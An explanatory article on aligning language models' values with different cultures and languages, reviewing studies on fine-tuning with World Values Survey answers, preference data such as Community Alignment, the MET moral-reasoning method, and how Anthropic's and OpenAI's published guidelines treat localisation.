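Training a model toward one position requires choosing whose position to use. Models' default answers tend to be closest to public opinion in Western countries, so using the same defaults everywhere would carry that bias into every language. This objection is weaker for questions such as whether a husband may hit his wife, where many people would want the same answer everywhere, whatever a local survey finds.

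Fitting a model's positions to each culture can make its advice about family or work more useful, and it gives a few companies less power to decide what is right for everyone. But it disadvantages people who disagree with the majority around them. If most people in a country think homosexuality is never justifiable, a gay teenager there would hear that view from the model too. The developer also has to guess the user's culture, and the results of Vicario and colleagues suggest that language is a poor guide to it.

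A fair account of the main views leaves the decision to the user and includes minority views alongside majority ones. It helps less when someone wants a recommendation, and the order and detail of the arguments can favour one side even if the model never states a conclusion. Like any neutral answer, it may also hide a leaning that reappears in other tasks. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* identifies an opportunity for Overton pluralism within particular groups. For example, a model could describe what Egyptians disagree about instead of giving an average Egyptian's opinion.

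A developer could also choose a different target for each kind of question. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test of whether models can judge the values in a text. It classifies an issue as "consensus" if law, science or ethical convention largely settles it, and as "pluralism" if no single standard applies. An acceptable answer to a consensus issue keeps to the settled position. For a pluralism issue, it covers the main perspectives without pushing one of them, and respects local laws and sensitivities.

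An experiment meant to show why a single standard would not work had Gemini 3.1 Pro play people of ten national backgrounds and judge whether the values in 500 answers were appropriate. Every pair of personas agreed on fewer than 90% of the answers, and the Arab persona agreed with either the German or the French one on fewer than 70%. Because one model played all ten roles, these figures reflect how it portrays cultural disagreement, which it may exaggerate.

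People can disagree about how to classify an issue. Chen and colleagues note that people in the United States may treat LGBT issues as a matter of individual rights, while many Arab countries treat them as violations of a moral code. Putting LGBT issues under either heading therefore takes a side. The requirements for pluralism issues can also conflict, because an answer can't both cover every main perspective and respect a local law that forbids one of them.

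### Fine-tuning on survey answers from 14 countries

Two studies from September 2026 tested the effects of fine-tuning models on World Values Survey answers to fit them to particular cultures. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six open-weight assistants with 4 to 9 billion parameters on answers from 14 countries, including Nigeria, Jordan, China, Bolivia and the United States. They used the answers of 20 people per country to 31 questions on topics such as trust, immigration and religion. Each prompt described one person's country, region, sex, age, class, education and marital status in English, and the model learned to give that person's answer. They then tested the models on the same questions for 80 other people per country.

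For a question with N ordered options, they measured how similar two answers are by

similarity = 1 − |difference between the answers| / (N − 1)

Neighbouring answers on a four-point scale have a similarity of 0.67. If the options have no order, the similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. Alignment is the average similarity between the model's answers and those of the people it imitates. Diversity is 1 minus the average similarity between the answers the model gives when imitating people from different countries. Both scores are multiplied by 100 below.

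Fine-tuning raised alignment in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but reduced diversity. Diversity ranged from 17.5 to 31.2 before training, already below the 37.9 of real respondents, and was at most 10.6 afterwards. The tuned models used an average of 1.1 to 1.7 different options per question, compared with 3.6 for people.

Part of this trade-off comes from how alignment is scored. Suppose 60% of people in every country choose option A and 40% choose B. A model that always answers A matches 60% of people. A model that gives each answer as often as people do matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% on average. The first model gets the better alignment score, even though its diversity is zero and the second model's is 48.

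The models also answered at temperature zero, where even a model that had correctly learned the 60–40 split would answer A for everyone. But they gave more varied answers at temperature zero before fine-tuning, so the training did make their answers depend less on whom they were imitating. Some of the lost variety was probably error, since their alignment was lower before fine-tuning.

The scoring doesn't explain every case. When the survey asked people how much they trust those of another nationality, 53.8% said "trust somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models always answered "do not trust very much". Always answering "trust somewhat" would have scored higher, because most people chose it.

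Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a small part of the network. In most settings, fewer than 10% of the neurons that were most active on these questions before training were still among the most active afterwards. They present this explanation as an interpretation and do not claim to have proved a cause.

They also warn that fine-tuning marginalises minorities, citing the Nigerian group that the models represented worst. They report that this group's alignment fell across all model families, but their detailed figures support this only for a second version of the training, which left out the American and Australian data.

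| Model | Diversity before | Diversity after, 14 countries | Nigerian group's alignment before | After, 14 countries | After, without US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 47.9 | 47.7 | 42.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 50.4 | 42.5 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 51.5 | 37.6 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 47.4 | 51.9 | 42.8 |
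| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 44.4 | 48.2 | 43.2 |

With all 14 countries in the training data, three models matched the group of Nigerians better than before, one hardly changed, and two became much worse. Leaving out two rich English-speaking countries did not help the group. These results are weak evidence about minorities in general, since they cover a single group that the researchers picked because models served it badly.

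### Helping one group at another's expense

Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tried a narrower correction. They used one survey question, which asks how important God is in a person's life on a scale from 1 to 10, and respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States. They divided the respondents into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and asked each model 100 times to answer as a member of each group. They measured the mismatch between the models' answers and the respondents' answers with the Wasserstein distance, divided by 9 so that it runs from 0 to 1.

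The five groups that Bielik-11B, a Polish model, matched worst were all American. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned it on those groups' most common answers to 236 other survey questions, none about religion. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The training took under 15 minutes on one graphics processor. On the question about God, the average distance for the five groups fell from 0.34 to 0.28, a 16.8% improvement.

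The match also improved for 20 of the 23 Slovak groups but worsened for 20 of the 23 Chinese ones. The distance for the Chinese groups rose by 50.2% on average, and the five groups with the worst match were now all Chinese and aged 50 or over. Across all 63 groups, the average distance rose by about 0.01, so Bielik represented people slightly worse overall.

Americans rate God's importance at 6.7 on average, Slovaks at 6.4 and Chinese people at 2.8. The training seems to have raised Bielik's ratings for every country, which made them more accurate for the more religious countries and less accurate for the secular one. A shift this general suggests that the model learned little about Americans in particular, although Czolgowski and Iyasele believe that it learned cultural patterns that transfer to new questions.

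The same method backfired with Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model. The five groups it matched worst were all Chinese, because it rated God's importance at 7 or 8 for almost everyone. After training on Chinese answers to other questions, it matched four of these five target groups even worse but 15 of the 17 American groups better.

In both studies, the losses were not visible in the average. Alignment rose in all of Zhang and colleagues' models while differences between countries nearly disappeared. In Bielik, the average change for the 58 non-target groups was not statistically significant, because Slovak gains offset much of the Chinese loss. Including Chinese respondents in Bielik's training data might not have solved the problem, since Zhang and colleagues trained on every country they tested and still got nearly uniform answers. Both studies used small models and only supervised fine-tuning,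 so preference optimisation could have different effects.

### What people can choose from in preference data

Preference optimisation is limited by the answers people can choose from. Suppose a user writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, a religious person can show which length or style they prefer, but not whether they would prefer a religious reply.

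*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced the Community Alignment dataset in July 2025, shows how common this situation is. The researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, and picked one of four answers to each. Two expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was a Llama model's default answer.

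People's preferences varied widely within every country. Most people were near the middle of both Inglehart–Welzel axes, but a substantial share fell clearly into each corner of the map. This counts against giving everyone in a country the same position.

The team then had 21 models answer the same requests freely. In English, all of them leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Most of people's preferences (59%) were more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any model's. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

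Developers usually collect candidate answers by sampling a model several times. When the team sampled four answers at a temperature of 1, the set included at least one answer that expressed traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one that expressed survival values 30% of the time. Changing the temperature did not reliably widen the range, because random variation in wording doesn't necessarily produce different values. Asking the model to write "four responses that represent diverse values" raised the figures to 60% and 53%. The team calls this negatively correlated sampling because including one kind of answer makes a second of the same kind less likely.

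The researchers tested whether the candidate answers affect what a model can learn, using prompts from PRISM, an existing preference dataset. GPT-4o chose the candidate that best expressed a given value, such as tradition, and the researchers trained Llama models on these choices with SFT, DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. GPT-4o then judged whether the trained model expressed that value better than the original did. Models trained on ordinary candidates won only about half the time, as expected by chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. Models trained on varied candidates from a single model won roughly 70% to 90% of the time.

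This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference data barely change a model's stances when the preferred and rejected answers express similar values. But the same GPT-4o judge picked the training answers and scored the results, so the experiment doesn't show that users would notice the difference. Each trained model learned to favour one value for everybody, which is easier than serving people who disagree.

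Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons between varied candidate answers, made by 3,603 people in the five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, which lets developers study disagreement. The dataset covers only five languages and no country in Africa or the Middle East.

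Even when people choose among varied candidate answers, their choices alone don't show why they made them. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* that people may prefer an answer because it is more fluent or useful, and that people with different priorities may choose the same answer. They therefore asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore which values should come first in specific situations. Participants' answers to abstract questionnaires only weakly predicted these priorities, so training a model on survey answers may not improve its advice.

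### Choosing moral grounds in the user's language

In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) try to improve how a model reasons about dilemmas in different languages instead of teaching it survey answers. The model first receives a list of 37 moral grounds in the user's language, including duty-based ethics and contractarianism, the idea that moral obligations rest on mutual agreement. It selects the grounds most relevant to the case, reasons from them in the same language, and gives a verdict.

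In one test case, a fire chief in Oregon thought that off-duty firefighters could keep the wood from trees they had cut down, and that he could take some too. The state ethics commission reprimanded him. The model must judge whether punishing the chief is acceptable from the perspective of a character who values both ethical conduct in public service and forgiveness for honest mistakes. The correct answer is "ambiguous". Qwen3-4B selected ten grounds but used only two, both about upholding standards, and answered that the punishment was acceptable.

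Lee and colleagues therefore added a training stage and called the result MET-D. The model reasons through artificial dilemmas, and the researchers train it on its attempts that reach the correct verdict. They need no human labels, because the stated priorities of the character in each dilemma determine the verdict. The table shows F1 scores, multiplied by 100, on a test in English, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. The team adapted the test cases to each setting instead of translating them literally, for example by replacing Amazon with the Korean company Naver.

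| Model | Original | MET, prompting only | MET-D, with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58.8 | 58.8 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.7 | 61.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma3-4B | 61.0 | 57.1 | 64.8 |

Prompting alone made little difference to the Qwen models and lowered Gemma's score, while MET-D raised the scores of all three models by between 3 and 4 points. The largest gain in any language was 12.9 points, for Qwen3-8B in Malay.

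These scores measure how well a model works out what a described character would think, not whether Korean or Indian readers would agree with its judgments. Lee and colleagues do see a link between culture and which grounds helped most. For example, contractarianism helped in Korean and Chinese, which they connect with Confucian ideas of obligation. But they offered such explanations after seeing the results, and another of their tests suggests that language matters more than culture. Training in either Korean or Hindi, which share a basic word order, raised the score in the other by 2.1 points. Training in Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4.

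MET-D also made Qwen3-4B reason in the user's language far more often, which lets users check the reasoning. Forcing the model to do so without MET-D training had lowered its score by about 2 points. However, Li and colleagues found that the language of reasoning can shift verdicts, so the method could increase cross-language drift.

The trained model still often fails to use the grounds it has selected. In a small check, it used 61% of them in English, up from 52%, and 37% in Chinese, up from 32%. Mentioning a ground is also easier than weighing it against others, which Lee and colleagues leave to future work.

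### What developers say they want

Anthropic trains its models on a published document that describes the character it wants them to have. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that by good values they mean care and ethical motivation, together with the practical wisdom to apply them, rather than "a fixed set of 'correct' values". They generally prefer judgment in context to strict rules. This leaves room for advice that takes local customs into account, but makes it harder to tell whether a difference in a model's answers between languages is good judgment or a fault.

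Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's constitution does not specify how the model's values should vary across languages. The company measured differences such as greater warmth in Hindi and greater rigour in English, but said it had not deliberately chosen this variation and did not know how much of it was desirable. To decide, it would need to understand and weigh the views of people who speak each language.

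In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) raises the related concern that a model trained on a constitution may reflect the culture of the particular groups who wrote it, even if the text never mentions a culture.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) explicitly limits how ChatGPT and the company's other consumer products can adapt to different places. The document ranks instructions by authority, with "guidelines" at the bottom, and the context of a conversation can override a guideline. Localization can change some guidelines but must never override any higher-level instruction, except to comply with the law. OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local laws. Other companies that build on its models are not bound by these limits.

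The rule applies to deliberate adaptation, whereas much of the drift researchers measure seems to be unintended. OpenAI also says its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. On contested topics, OpenAI's aim is closest to giving a fair account of the main views. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the document forbids steering users by leaving out or selectively emphasising important perspectives. An answer about climate policy, for example, should include both economic and environmental arguments.

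In August 2025, OpenAI reported that it had asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review how its models behave on value-sensitive topics. It used their feedback to clarify or change parts of its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, though it did not adopt every proposal. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. Participants could explain their choices in their native language, but they all had to read English, which excluded people who can use a chatbot only in another language. Those people have the most at stake when answers in their language differ from the English ones.
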